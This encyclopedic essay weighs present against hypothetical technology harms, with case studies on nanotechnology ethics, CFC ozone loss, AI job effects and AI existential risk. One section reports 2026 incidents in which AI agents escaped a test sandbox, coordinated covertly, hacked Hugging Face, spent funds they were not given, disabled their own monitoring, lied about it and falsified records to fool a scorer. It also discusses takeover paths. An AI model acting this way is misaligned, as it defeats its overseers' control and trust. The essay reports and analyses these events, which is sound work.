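# Present and hypothetical harms of emerging technologies, and whether debating the hypothetical slows beneficial development

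## Two kinds of worry about new technology

The ethics of emerging technology studies the moral questions that a technology raises while it is still in development or newly on sale. People in this field, and the officials and companies they advise, disagree about which harms to focus on. Some would focus on harm that a technology is already doing. Others would keep some attention for harm that nobody has seen yet but that a later form of the technology might cause. Critics of looking ahead say that it uses up attention, delays useful research and holds up rules on present problems. Defenders reply that early attention takes little effort and that some harms are irreversible. The dispute has arisen over genetically modified rice, nanotechnology and bacteria built from mirror-image molecules, and it is now loudest over artificial intelligence (AI).

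### The terms

The philosopher Philip Brey (2012), in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, defines an emerging technology as one still largely or wholly at the research and development stage. It may have laboratory prototypes and experimental uses, but few or no serious products are available to the public. The driverless car was an emerging technology while only test engineers rode in it. Brey's contrasting example is the internet, which is not an emerging technology because its users encounter the moral problems themselves and report them. AI fits the definition awkwardly because people use many AI products every day while laboratories work on the successors. Much of the disagreement over AI comes from people not talking about the same generation of products.

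A present harm is one that is occurring or has occurred, and for which there is recorded evidence. A hypothetical harm is one that people infer from a mechanism, a trend or an imagined later version of a technology, but that nobody has yet observed. Mobile phones have raised both kinds of worry. Talking on the phone distracts drivers, and substantial but contested research already supported restricting it when Burgess (2007) reviewed the subject in *Mobile Phones and Service Stations*. The idea that a phone might ignite petrol vapour at a filling station was hypothetical. British safety officers acted on it without any research in the late 1980s, when the first handsets began to appear in an area officially classed as hazardous.

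Present and hypothetical harms differ in the evidence for them, not in their size or how soon they might occur. A hypothetical harm may be a scorched forecourt or the end of a civilisation, next month or next century. It need not be far-fetched either. Brey points out that people knew early on that nuclear power would leave radioactive waste, whatever form the reactors took. A hypothetical harm becomes a present one once somebody documents a case.

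A false alarm is a restriction imposed against a risk that later proves not to exist. The ban on phones at petrol pumps turned out to be one. Burgess found no verified fire anywhere that a phone had started, and Richard Coates, a fire adviser at BP, investigated the alleged incidents worldwide and attributed them to static electricity from the human body. The FCC, the American telecommunications regulator, tells consumers in *Wireless Phones at Gas Stations* that testing has not established a dangerous link between phones and fuel vapour. Hansen and Tickner use a stricter definition in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. A government authority must have acted against the suspected risk, and later evidence must show with at least "high confidence", which begins at 67 per cent on the scale they borrow from climate science, that the activity did not pose it. A scare that produces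 no regulation does not meet this definition, and the phone ban may not either, since oil companies did much of the enforcing.

A missed warning is a real risk that someone credibly reported but that the people in charge did not act on in time. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) is largely a collection of missed warnings, including those about leaded petrol. At a one-day hearing in the United States in 1925, many experts warned that leaded petrol was likely to damage health. Needleman and Gee recount in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that the phase-out began only in the 1970s, and Europe was still completing it in 2005.

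Guarding against one of these errors usually means accepting more of the other. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, take two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms run heart tests on many healthy people with mild chest pain so that they send home very few who are in danger. Criminal courts accept the opposite error, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. Each institution has settled which mistake it would rather make. With a new technology, nobody has had practice making that choice, and the parties may not even agree on which mistake is worse.

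An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. One example is the impact of a very large asteroid. A pandemic that kills millions and then passes does not qualify. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) uses the term only for extinction, because that is what most people in the AI debate have in mind, but notes that the philosopher Toby Ord also counts an irreversible collapse of civilisation or a permanent dystopia.

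A moratorium is a halt, agreed or ordered, to a line of research or the use of a technology, usually until some condition is met. For example, a town might stop issuing permits for houses on a flood plain until engineers have redrawn the flood map.

### From nanotechnology to AI

In 2003 three researchers at the University of Toronto, Anisa Mnyusiwalla, Abdallah Daar and Peter Singer (a bioethicist, not the philosopher of the same name), complained that ethics was lagging behind nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and devices at a scale of billionths of a metre. They had found few serious publications on nanotechnology's ethical, legal and social implications, and warned that nanomaterials would face a moratorium unless scholars closed the gap at once. On this view, early attention to ethics would help the technology continue to develop.

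Scholars answered the call. In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) counted a dedicated journal, at least ten books and more than a hundred papers and reports. But they judged most of this work too futuristic, since it dwelt on such things as implants that read thoughts. Few ethicists were asking about deep-brain stimulation, which helps patients with Parkinson's disease but can also alter their moods and even their personalities, or about remote monitoring, which was likely to change how patients deal with doctors and hospitals. Nordmann and Rip called the futuristic work "speculative ethics", a critics' name for moral debate about technologies that do not exist and may never exist. They attributed its growth to the most visionary promoters, who were the first to ask for ethical consideration because philosophers who discuss a technology's powers make those powers more credible.

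Three years later, Brey described two mistakes an ethicist can make. One is to get lost in idle speculation that rests mostly on mistaken forecasts. The other is to say nothing because nobody yet knows which devices will come out of the laboratory. Researchers in Toronto had worried about silence in 2003, while Nordmann and Rip worried about speculation, and both complaints could have been fair when they were made.

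The same quarrel over AI began before 2023. Price and Connelly mention that a Cambridge research centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, had been trying since 2016 to cover short-term and long-term concerns together. The quarrel reached newspapers and heads of government in 2023, after an open letter in March asked for a temporary halt to AI development and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, left Google to speak about its dangers. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, replied within weeks that experts had been warning about AI's present risks for many years, and asked readers to look at the problems of today. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender listed such problems in Scientific American: wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, routine discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that subjects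 workers to wage theft. An editorial in the journal *Nature* called for an end to talk of AI doomsday. Price, a philosopher, and Connelly, a historian, answered that people can worry about two things at once. Both have held senior posts at Cambridge centres that study existential risk.

The AI debate closely parallels the one over nanotechnology, with two differences. Nordmann and Rip wanted to discuss open questions about treatments and devices then under development, while the critics of 2023 could point to people AI systems had already harmed. Also, many of those who warned about future forms of AI were leading scientists in the field rather than outside ethicists.

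The two sides now have largely separate literatures. AI ethics research has long dealt with injustice and tangible harm, while AI safety research has mostly tried to anticipate what more capable systems might do. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, gathered 3,555 papers, about half from each field, and had a language model score how far each one engaged with the other field and how far it joined the concerns of both. They classed 95.4 per cent as disengaged and only 32 papers as radical confrontation, their term for a direct effort to discredit the other side. The 95.4 per cent figure reflects silence more than hostility, since a paper on biased credit scoring that never mentions runaway machines is classed with one whose author refuses on principle to discuss them. Still, the open quarrel seems to take place mostly outside research papers.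 Swoboda and colleagues likewise found the case against existential-risk talk mainly in interviews, opinion pieces and blog posts.

### Three claims that people run together

Nordmann and Rip warned of a "twofold danger" in speculative ethics: present developments go unquestioned because nobody is paying attention to them, and worries about the most futuristic visions cast a shadow on all the ongoing work. Anyone assessing these two charges has to distinguish them from each other and from the claim they are usually used against.

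The distraction argument is that attention to hypothetical harms reduces attention to present ones. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes it as an argument about finite resources, in which talent, money and attention devoted to unlikely catastrophes are not available for harms that already fall on marginalised groups. As a small example, signs about phones at filling stations drew attention away from the real cause of a rise in fires at American stations, which was the static charge that drivers pick up when they get back into the car during refuelling.

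The delay argument is the claim that concern about hypothetical harms slows beneficial research or use. It appears most often in criticism of the precautionary principle, the rule that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone protection against serious harm. Hansen and Tickner report that critics expect the principle to produce many rules against minor or non-existent risks, depriving society of the economic, environmental and health benefits of whatever those rules hold back.

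The case for early attention is that some hypothetical harms deserve study or action before there is evidence of damage. Price and Connelly express this as a rule of thumb for any hazardous pursuit: the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it has to be before one can safely ignore it. Asking for study is different from asking for action, because a research grant costs little, while a ban may mean losing the technology.

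The distraction and delay arguments are claims about cause and effect. If a survey found that people who read about AI catastrophe cared no less about biased software afterwards, that would be evidence against the distraction argument. The delay argument involves more steps, because it requires showing that a project slowed down, that concern about a hypothetical harm slowed it, and that the project would have done good. The case for early attention is a judgement about what is worth doing, so findings about distraction or delay can't settle it alone. Early attention could slow some work and still be worthwhile, as a fire drill can be even though it interrupts the working day.

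One can therefore accept any of the three arguments and reject the others. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, accept the case for early attention but want present harms discussed as well, so they don't need the distraction argument. Hansen and Tickner favour early action but resist the delay argument, because they think well-designed precautions can stimulate innovation even when the risk turns out to be unreal. A nanotechnologist who loses a grant because the public fears mind-reading implants has reason to accept the delay argument, but may still think that the toxicity of nanoparticles gets enough attention. One can also accept both the delay argument and the case for early attention. The council of the town with the flood plain may know that a moratorium will delay some houses that would have stayed dry, and still vote for it.

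Someone who thinks that talk of extinction crowds out talk of wrongful arrests need not favor faster development either, and can consistently want companies to stop for a while. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* treats broad support for the 2023 call for a research moratorium as common ground between AI ethics and AI safety, though it also lists the distraction argument among the main things that divide them. That common ground had limits, since Mittelstadt and Wachter mentioned the March letter calling for the moratorium, alongside Hinton's warnings, when they asked readers not to mistake science fiction for science.

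### Too much restraint, or too little

Critics of speculation disagree about how it does damage. Some worry that it leads to too much restraint. Nanowerk's *Ethical discussions concerning nanotechnology are often too futuristic* (2009), a news release about Nordmann and Rip's article, reports the concern that imaginative ethical debate can make a technology look unnecessarily bad when it is far from fully developed. In AI, the worry is about premature law. An article in The Conversation, *No, AI probably won't kill us all*, argued that rushed rules would favour established companies and stifle small and open-source developers.

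In the other version, speculation lets companies escape rules on what they are doing now. Swoboda and colleagues collect several statements of this view before criticising it. One member of the group works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the March 2023 letter. The *Nature* editorial held that doomsday talk feeds a race between nations, encourages investment and weakens calls for regulation. The philosopher David Thorstad wrote that technology companies use talk of existential risk to present themselves as safety-minded, which reduces the pressure on them over the harms they cause today. On this view, fear of catastrophe also advertises the product by implying that it is powerful. Nordmann and Rip had a similar suspicion about nanotechnology. The same Nanowerk release that warns about nanotechnology being cast in a bad light also faults ethicists for going along with the promoters'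 grand visions.

Swoboda and colleagues name among the sceptics both Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who sees the extinction story as a diversion spread by people heavily invested in AI companies, and Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, who said that AI's current problems deserve full attention. A regulator could do little to satisfy both complaints, because if speculation brings too much restraint, the remedy is fewer or later rules, whereas if it protects companies, the remedy is stricter rules now on products already in use.

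Both complaints can be true if they concern different people. A licence to train large AI models might keep a small laboratory out of the market and leave a large company's existing products untouched. The article in The Conversation nearly makes this point when it quotes Emad Mostaque, then head of the AI company Stability AI, who described licences as "kinda moat". Evidence that developers were restrained would be postponed research or a product that never reached its users. Evidence that they escaped regulation would be, for instance, a bill on hiring software or face recognition that stalled while legislators debated hypothetical machines.

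## What makes a concern speculative

A critic who calls a concern speculative may mean that the technology does not exist, that it exists but has hurt nobody yet, that nobody can explain how it would cause harm, or that the harm is decades away. People also confuse how severe a harm would be with how speculative it is, because the most frightening forecasts often have the least evidence. A concern can be speculative in one of these senses but much less so in another. For instance, nobody has built mirror-image bacteria, but biologists can explain in some detail why such cells might escape an immune system.

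Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, criticized the labels that AI researchers tend to use to separate present from hypothetical concerns. "Near-term" usually refers to issues such as data privacy and self-driving car accidents, and "long-term" to issues such as superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Writers used the terms inconsistently, sometimes within a single definition. One policy guide defined near-term issues by date, as those society is dealing with today, but long-term issues by technology, as those that arise mainly once AI is much more advanced.

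Prunkl and Whittlestone replaced the distinction between near-term and long-term AI research with four dimensions, each a spectrum. The first is capabilities, which ranges from research on current AI systems to research on much more advanced ones. The second is impacts, which ranges from AI's immediate effects on society to effects much further in the future. The third is certainty, which ranges from effects that people understand fairly well to more uncertain and speculative ones. The fourth is extremity, which ranges from research on effects of every size to research that prioritizes those that may be especially large. The first two dimensions concern time, while Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that certainty and extremity are better seen as motives for choosing a subject. These motives conflict, because anyone looking for the largest possible effects usually has to accept weaker evidence.

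Separating capabilities from impacts draws attention to the long-run effects of technology already in use, which the old labels obscured. Unfair decisions by today's algorithms might entrench inequality for generations, and services that rely on personal data might permanently change people's expectations of privacy. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers had neglected such questions, and described most of their own work as addressing them.

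The old labels also led people to misunderstand each other's arguments. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that superhuman AI could threaten humanity, citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on it arriving soon. Etzioni had used evidence about timing to dispute a claim about severity. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem in advance.

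Their list has no separate entry for whether the harm has occurred, which is what distinguishes a present harm from a hypothetical one. It needs one because scientists sometimes understand a mechanism before any damage appears, and sometimes measure damage before they know the cause. The table below adds this entry and applies the resulting five questions to biased hiring software, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, the gases once common in spray cans and refrigerators), and rogue AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by operating computers on their own and go beyond what their users or makers allow).

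| | Biased hiring software | Ozone loss from CFCs, as of 1974 | Rogue AI agents, as of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the technology exist? | Yes | Yes, in homes around the world | Yes for agents that can break into other companies' systems; no known agent could seize lasting control |
| Has the harm occurred? | Yes, in documented cases | Nobody had measured any | Break-ins and weakened monitoring, yes; lasting loss of human control, no |
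| Is the mechanism understood? | Yes where the rule is explicit, less so where software learned it from data | Yes in outline, but untested in the upper atmosphere | Partly |
| How far off is it? | Now | Decades, for most of the damage | Break-ins now; experts disagree about anything larger |
| How severe is it? | Serious for the applicant, and correctable | Worldwide and slow to reverse | Limited so far; human extinction in the worst forecasts |

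Some cases of alleged bias in hiring software are easier to classify as present harms than others. In 2022 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, alleging that its software automatically rejected women aged 55 and over and men aged 60 and over. The agency said that more than 200 qualified applicants were turned away, and the company settled for $365,000 the next year. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental program that had learned to mark women down from ten years of mostly male résumés. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the program to evaluate candidates. If so, the case is harder to classify, because the program was biased but no applicant was rejected as a result.

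### The ozone prediction

The CFC case went from a calculation on paper to an international treaty in thirteen years. Thomas Midgley, the engineer who had earlier introduced leaded petrol, developed CFCs in the late 1920s as refrigerants that would not burn or poison people. By the early 1970s, the chemist James Lovelock could detect them in air far from any factory. In 1973, he and two colleagues wrote in *Nature* that the presence of CFCs there posed no conceivable hazard.

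Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, disagreed in the same journal in June 1974. CFCs were safe in a kitchen because they hardly react with anything. For the same reason, nothing in the lower atmosphere would break them down, and they would drift up over the years into the stratosphere, where the ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Ultraviolet light there would split chlorine atoms off the CFC molecules, and each chlorine atom (Cl) would attack ozone (O₃) in a cycle:

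Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, transfers it to a free oxygen atom, and can then react with another ozone molecule. A single chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction removes it. Molina and Rowland also estimated that CFCs would stay in the atmosphere for 40 to 150 years, so the damage would continue for decades after factories stopped making them.

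Nobody had measured any loss of ozone at this point. But scientists could check each step of the chemistry, and within a few years they had measured the reaction rates in laboratories and used balloon-borne instruments to find chlorine monoxide (ClO) in the stratosphere. The size of the effect was much harder to estimate. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual loss at about 7 per cent in 1976, about 16 per cent in 1979 and between 2 and 4 per cent in 1984. The United States had already banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, based on the chemistry.

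The Vienna Convention, which governments signed in March 1985, committed them to research and cooperation but not to cuts. Two months later, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station at Halley Bay was about a third lower than in earlier decades. No model had predicted this. Molina and Rowland had expected a slow loss, mostly high in the stratosphere, but the Antarctic loss was fast and lower down. Later research showed that the icy clouds of the polar winter give chlorine compounds a surface on which they turn into more reactive forms, a step missing from the 1974 account.

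For two years scientists argued over whether chlorine, shifting air currents or the solar cycle had caused the ozone hole. In August and September 1987 a research aircraft flew into it from Chile, and its instruments measured less ozone where there was more chlorine monoxide. On 16 September, two weeks before the scientists released their findings, diplomats in Montreal signed a protocol under which industrial countries would halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments turned the cut into a phase-out.

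By the definition used here, ozone loss was a hypothetical harm until 1985. But unlike mind-reading implants, the sort of thing Nordmann and Rip complained about, it involved chemicals already in household products, and scientists could test the mechanism. Forecasters identified the cause correctly but got the location, speed and amount of the loss wrong. A regulator who waited for them to get all of this right would not have acted by 1987, when the Montreal Protocol was signed.

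### When present harms add up

The table treats each harm separately. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, considers what happens when they interact. In the usual picture of AI catastrophe, which Kasirzadeh calls decisive, an abrupt, large-scale event kills everyone or permanently cripples civilisation. Bostrom's best-known illustration is a superintelligent machine with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, which gets rid of people because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain useful material. Kasirzadeh's alternative is accumulative risk, in which smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's ability to recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

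In the decisive version, the harm starts with one system that has access to nearly everything and becomes harder to stop with each success. The accumulative version involves many unremarkable systems, each of which disturbs only the institutions near it, and there may be partial recoveries along the way. Kasirzadeh compares the accumulative version to climate change, where no single emission matters much.

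The paper's worked example is set in 2040. Propaganda tailored to each reader has made public debate nearly impossible, household devices are easy to break into, and governments of every kind watch their citizens. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets that were already unstable crash, people who no longer believe official announcements riot, and governments busy with their own emergencies fail to coordinate while regional conflicts grow into wars. A healthier society might have survived the blackout, but the earlier harms have left this one unable to cope.

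If smaller harms can accumulate into a catastrophe, AI problems can't be neatly divided into present and far-future ones. Geoffrey Hinton told CNN in 2023 that his worries were different from those of Timnit Gebru, whose concerns were not "existentially serious". On the accumulative view, he could not know that, because mass surveillance or routine deception might turn out to contribute to a catastrophe. A law that protects people from unfair profiling this year might also slightly reduce existential risk. Kasirzadeh claims this only for social harms that could damage whole systems.

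To the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or permanently losing its prospects, Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. Although the pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, it is weak evidence that they do permanent damage, since most of those economies later recovered. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that this is a reason for central oversight of the most advanced AI and for better monitoring, similar to how financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. But the paper leaves open how to set the thresholds at which accumulated damage becomes dangerous, and without them the people monitoring would not know when to raise a warning.

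So the accumulative catastrophe is itself a hypothetical harm, and a fairly uncertain one. But Kasirzadeh does undermine the habit of putting each topic in only one category. Surveillance is a present harm to the person it silences and, on this account, may also contribute to a catastrophe that nobody has seen.

### Present harms with uncertain causes

Kasirzadeh's scenario includes economic disruption. The evidence that AI is already destroying jobs, as many people believe, is less clear than the term "present harm" suggests. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. The researchers extended the 2005 to 2019 growth trend in white-collar employment to the present, which gave about 33.4 million jobs. The actual number was about 31.9 million. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while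 the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

According to the report, most of the missing 1.5 million are people employers never hired, not people they dismissed. In industries that use a lot of AI, the entry-level share of advertised vacancies was 3 to 8 per cent below its average since 2021, while the share across the wider economy barely changed. This pattern is consistent with AI being a cause, but the researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may account for part of the gap.

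Goldman Sachs used a different measure, layoffs blamed on AI, and got a much smaller total of 208,000. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares that total with 319,000 new construction jobs building data centres. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the layoffs go back to May 2023 and that only about 1,200 of them came in October 2026. In mid-November, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) had described Goldman's view that the wave of AI layoffs was merely late and that employers would keep hiring and firing little for another year.

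The 1.5 million is a shortfall against a trend and the 208,000 is a tally of layoffs, so they can differ by a factor of seven without contradicting each other. Either could mislead about AI. The shortfall depends on the assumption that office work would have kept growing as it did before the pandemic. The tally depends on what companies choose to say. Some executives may blame AI for layoffs because that is more flattering than admitting to weak sales, while others may prefer not to mention AI at all. Wilkins adds that evidence of productivity gains from AI at work is still scarce, which would be odd if AI were doing the work of hundreds of thousands of people.

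Edlich and Slok (2026), writing for the investment firm Apollo, tried to isolate the effect statistically in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*. They compared occupations where people use Anthropic's AI model Claude heavily with occupations where they use it little, before and after 2023. Across 321 occupations, they found no detectable effect on employment, but they did find a 6.7 per cent decline in real wage growth where use was heavy, concentrated among the lowest earners. Their data end in 2025, so they do not cover any change in hiring during 2026. Still, the study raises the possibility that AI is making workers' raises smaller, which counts of layoffs or missing jobs would not detect.

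Researchers are now roughly where ozone scientists were between 1985 and 1987, because they have measured a shortfall in jobs but dispute its cause. Ozone scientists could send aircraft to gather evidence, whereas there is no record of why a company never hired someone. The shortfall is real, as someone who wants regulators to concentrate on lost jobs rather than on conjecture about extinction would say. Its link to AI is an inference, as Molina and Rowland's link between spray cans and ozone loss was, and so far less evidence supports it.

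### When a hypothetical harm happens

For years, people warned that an AI agent might break into another organisation's computers without being told to, and in July 2026 agents did. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit known software weaknesses, and had loosened the usual safeguards to see their full abilities. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, recounts how agents got out of a test environment that OpenAI had intended to isolate and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. Ajeya Cotra, whose team studied the agents' behaviour afterwards, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

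More cases followed, and by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 incidents, which Forlini describes in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one, a model got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) covers two further cases, both from October. One agent switched off automatic alerts to the security team because it thought an earlier instruction not to send messages applied to them. Another removed a monitor while moving a program and then told the user that it had not. OpenAI suggested that this might be harmless over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation.

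There are other cases. In *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (METR, 2026), the research group METR lists 44 in which agents took steps clearly against a user's intention, and finds both overreach and deception in 25 of them. An incident can appear in such a catalogue even if it injured no one. In its early account of the July breach, Hugging Face said the incident involved several stolen credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and reported no sign that anyone had altered its public models.

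The incidents confirm part of an older theory. Writers on existential risk have long argued that a machine with almost any goal will find the same intermediate aims useful, such as acquiring resources. Kasirzadeh discusses this claim under the name instrumental convergence. The agents in July were only trying to pass a test, but they gathered passwords and access rights and shared them with one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that some stopped working on their own tasks and collected whatever might help the group. This behavior matches the predicted pattern on a small scale, and it occurred without any malicious goal.

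It is much less clear that the incidents confirm the fear of a machine takeover. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that the agent had basically cheated, not gone rogue. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, accepted the word "rogue" because the behaviour was so far outside what OpenAI intended, but not in the sense of a machine with evil plans. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, the journalist Higgins (2026) blames poor restrictions on the agents and a press too willing to repeat the industry's story about how powerful its products are. OpenAI concedes much of the point about restrictions. It had not applied the protections it uses on its public products, and in later tests those protections made the models more than a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure. Higgins also plays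 down the hacking, which is less convincing because OpenAI and Hugging Face both describe an intrusion.

Cotra, speaking personally, considers the same events more than halfway from the simple cheating of six months earlier to a full takeover, because of the scale of the agents' cooperation and their attempts to falsify their own records. The agents did this to fool an automated scorer, but falsified records could also mislead people. In Cotra's account, a hidden group of agents would next have to survive inside an AI company, recruit newer models and gradually gain control of the business while governments came to depend on it. None of that has happened. Judging whether the world is halfway there requires knowing how hard the remaining steps are, and the July agents' behavior provides little evidence about that because they were hardly trying to hide from people. Their behavior does make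 it harder to argue that agents would never take the first steps toward a takeover.

OpenAI calls the breach a "warning shot". In late May, its staff had seen an agent using the forbidden message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how much it mattered. OpenAI added four June incidents to its list in October, and it had not known about three of them until August or September. Anyone who asked in July whether an AI model had ever spent a stranger's cryptocurrency to finish a task would have heard that the danger was hypothetical. Similarly, in the 1980s, a NASA satellite recorded the ozone thinning over Antarctica, but NASA's software flagged the readings as probable errors.

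## The argument that ethics should not speculate, and the replies

People who warned about rogue agents before July 2026 argued that if AI models learned to act on their own, then somebody would have to contain them. In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) argued that much ethical writing abuses such "if and then" sentences. The article is mainly about human enhancement, meaning proposals for new senses, machines that read minds and lives without a fixed end. Nordmann criticises opponents of these proposals as much as supporters, because both discuss them as though they were about to become real. He exempts spectacles, cosmetic surgery and Viagra, since they work on ordinary bodies and people can already buy them.

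Nordmann complains that speculative ethics depends on sleight of hand, that it uses up ethical concern needed elsewhere, and that its questions make no sense. The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that speculation is a red herring, because ethicists should work on whatever is most valuable, and they cannot judge how valuable a topic is from the fact that it is speculative.

### How "if" becomes "then"

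An if-and-then statement begins with a technology that might be possible and ends with a consequence that seems to need attention now. Along the way, the writer stops treating the technology as hypothetical. Nordmann calls this foreshortening the conditional, and illustrates it with research on ageing. It is reasonable to say that if people could conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounts to murder. Foreshortening the conditional turns this into an accusation that anyone who doubts the research is complicit in murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed.

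Roache pointed out that Nordmann does not attribute the murder accusation to anybody. The anti-ageing campaigner Aubrey de Grey, whom Nordmann quotes on the same subject, said only that preventing a death by defeating ageing is no different from preventing it with medicine. But Nordmann also gives real examples. A 2006 Guardian article reported a forecast that within 30 years people would live to 110 and routinely use brain implants, and called this anything but far-fetched on the grounds that others were predicting even more. James Wilsdon, of the think tank Demos, described in half a sentence enhancement technologies moving from science fiction into the laboratory and eventually the marketplace.

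A conditional can be true even if its condition is never met. Suppose a mind-reading device has a 1 per cent chance of being built this century and, once built, a 50 per cent chance of destroying privacy. The overall chance that it destroys privacy is 0.5 per cent. An article that discusses only the second step gives readers a figure a hundred times too high.

Ethicists can avoid this problem and still discuss future technologies if they keep their claims explicitly conditional. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Seth Lazar proposes asking what hazards and opportunities a particular capability would create in society as it is now. For example, a few large companies already control the platforms on which AI agents will operate, so capable agents would tend to concentrate power further. Lazar presents this as one tendency among many and does not predict the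 overall result. In *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics* (2023), Johnson and Romanis similarly ask scholars to explain the value of their speculation and to avoid technological determinism, the belief that a technology's properties alone determine its effects on society. They note that much of the literature on artificial placentas makes clear that existing devices cannot replace pregnancy.

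Lazar also claims that conditional statements cannot plausibly add to hype. That seems too strong, because a reader can forget the "if".

### What nature allows and what engineers can build

Something is physically possible if it breaks no law of nature, and technically possible if people can build it. Nordmann thinks that many promises about nanotechnology rest on taking physical possibility as proof of technical possibility. The logician Alasdair Urquhart had made a similar complaint about the philosophy of mind. Urquhart argued that a machine that passes for human in conversation may exist as a mathematical object, but whether anyone could build it depends on how much computation it needs.

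Nordmann and Rip applied the distinction to brain implants in their 2009 plea for less speculation. Many brain functions have no simple location, and the brain adapts to an implant by shifting work to other areas, so nobody could predict how brain and device would perform together. Sensors and imaging were improving quickly, but mind-reading would also require progress in linguistics, cognitive psychology and neurophysiology, which advance more slowly. They had the same doubt about nanomedicine, where ethicists were already worrying about tests that would find untreatable diseases. A test that produces more data does not improve diagnosis until somebody shows which measurements indicate which disease.

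Later writers mostly accept the distinction but try to make it a matter of degree. de Jong (2025), in *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, uses NASA's nine-step scale of technical maturity. On the lowest three steps, while researchers are still establishing that a technology can work, de Jong recommends studying what people hope for from it, who promotes those hopes and what values underlie them. Questions about consequences become useful on the middle steps, as prototypes appear, and become the main concern on the top three. De Jong makes an exception for possible catastrophes. Quantum computing is still on the lowest steps, but its consequences deserve study now because a large quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects communications. Even then, de Jong wants some sign that the machine is feasible.

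Lazar instead asks whether a system lies within the "technological horizon", the range of futures that people can understand reasonably well from current technology and institutions. AI agents that can use a computer as well as a competent person were within it in 2025. Lazar thinks AI able to transform every part of society probably was too, because it would resemble existing systems in design and arrive in a recognisable world. Lazar concedes that if either assumption is wrong, ethical work on such AI is neither feasible nor urgent.

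### The brain-computer forecast

Nordmann's best example of a bad forecast comes from the draft minutes of a 2006 workshop on links between brains and computers. Totally paralysed patients had learned to spell words on a screen by concentrating. They could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, in 2006. According to the minutes, communication might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate.

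The result depends on what "a similar rate" means. If the speed rises by the same amount each year, it is 40 + 9.5*t* bits a minute, where *t* is the number of years after 2006. If it rises by the same percentage each year, it is 40 × 20^(*t*/4) bits a minute, because it had multiplied by 20 in four years. Ordinary conversation is around 160 words a minute, or about 7,700 bits a minute at Nordmann's 8 bits per letter and six characters per word, including the space.

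| | Same amount each year | Same percentage each year |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly increase | 9.5 bits a minute | 111 per cent |
| Speed in 2020 | About 170 bits a minute | About 1.4 million bits a minute |
| Year it reaches natural speech | About 2810 | 2013 |

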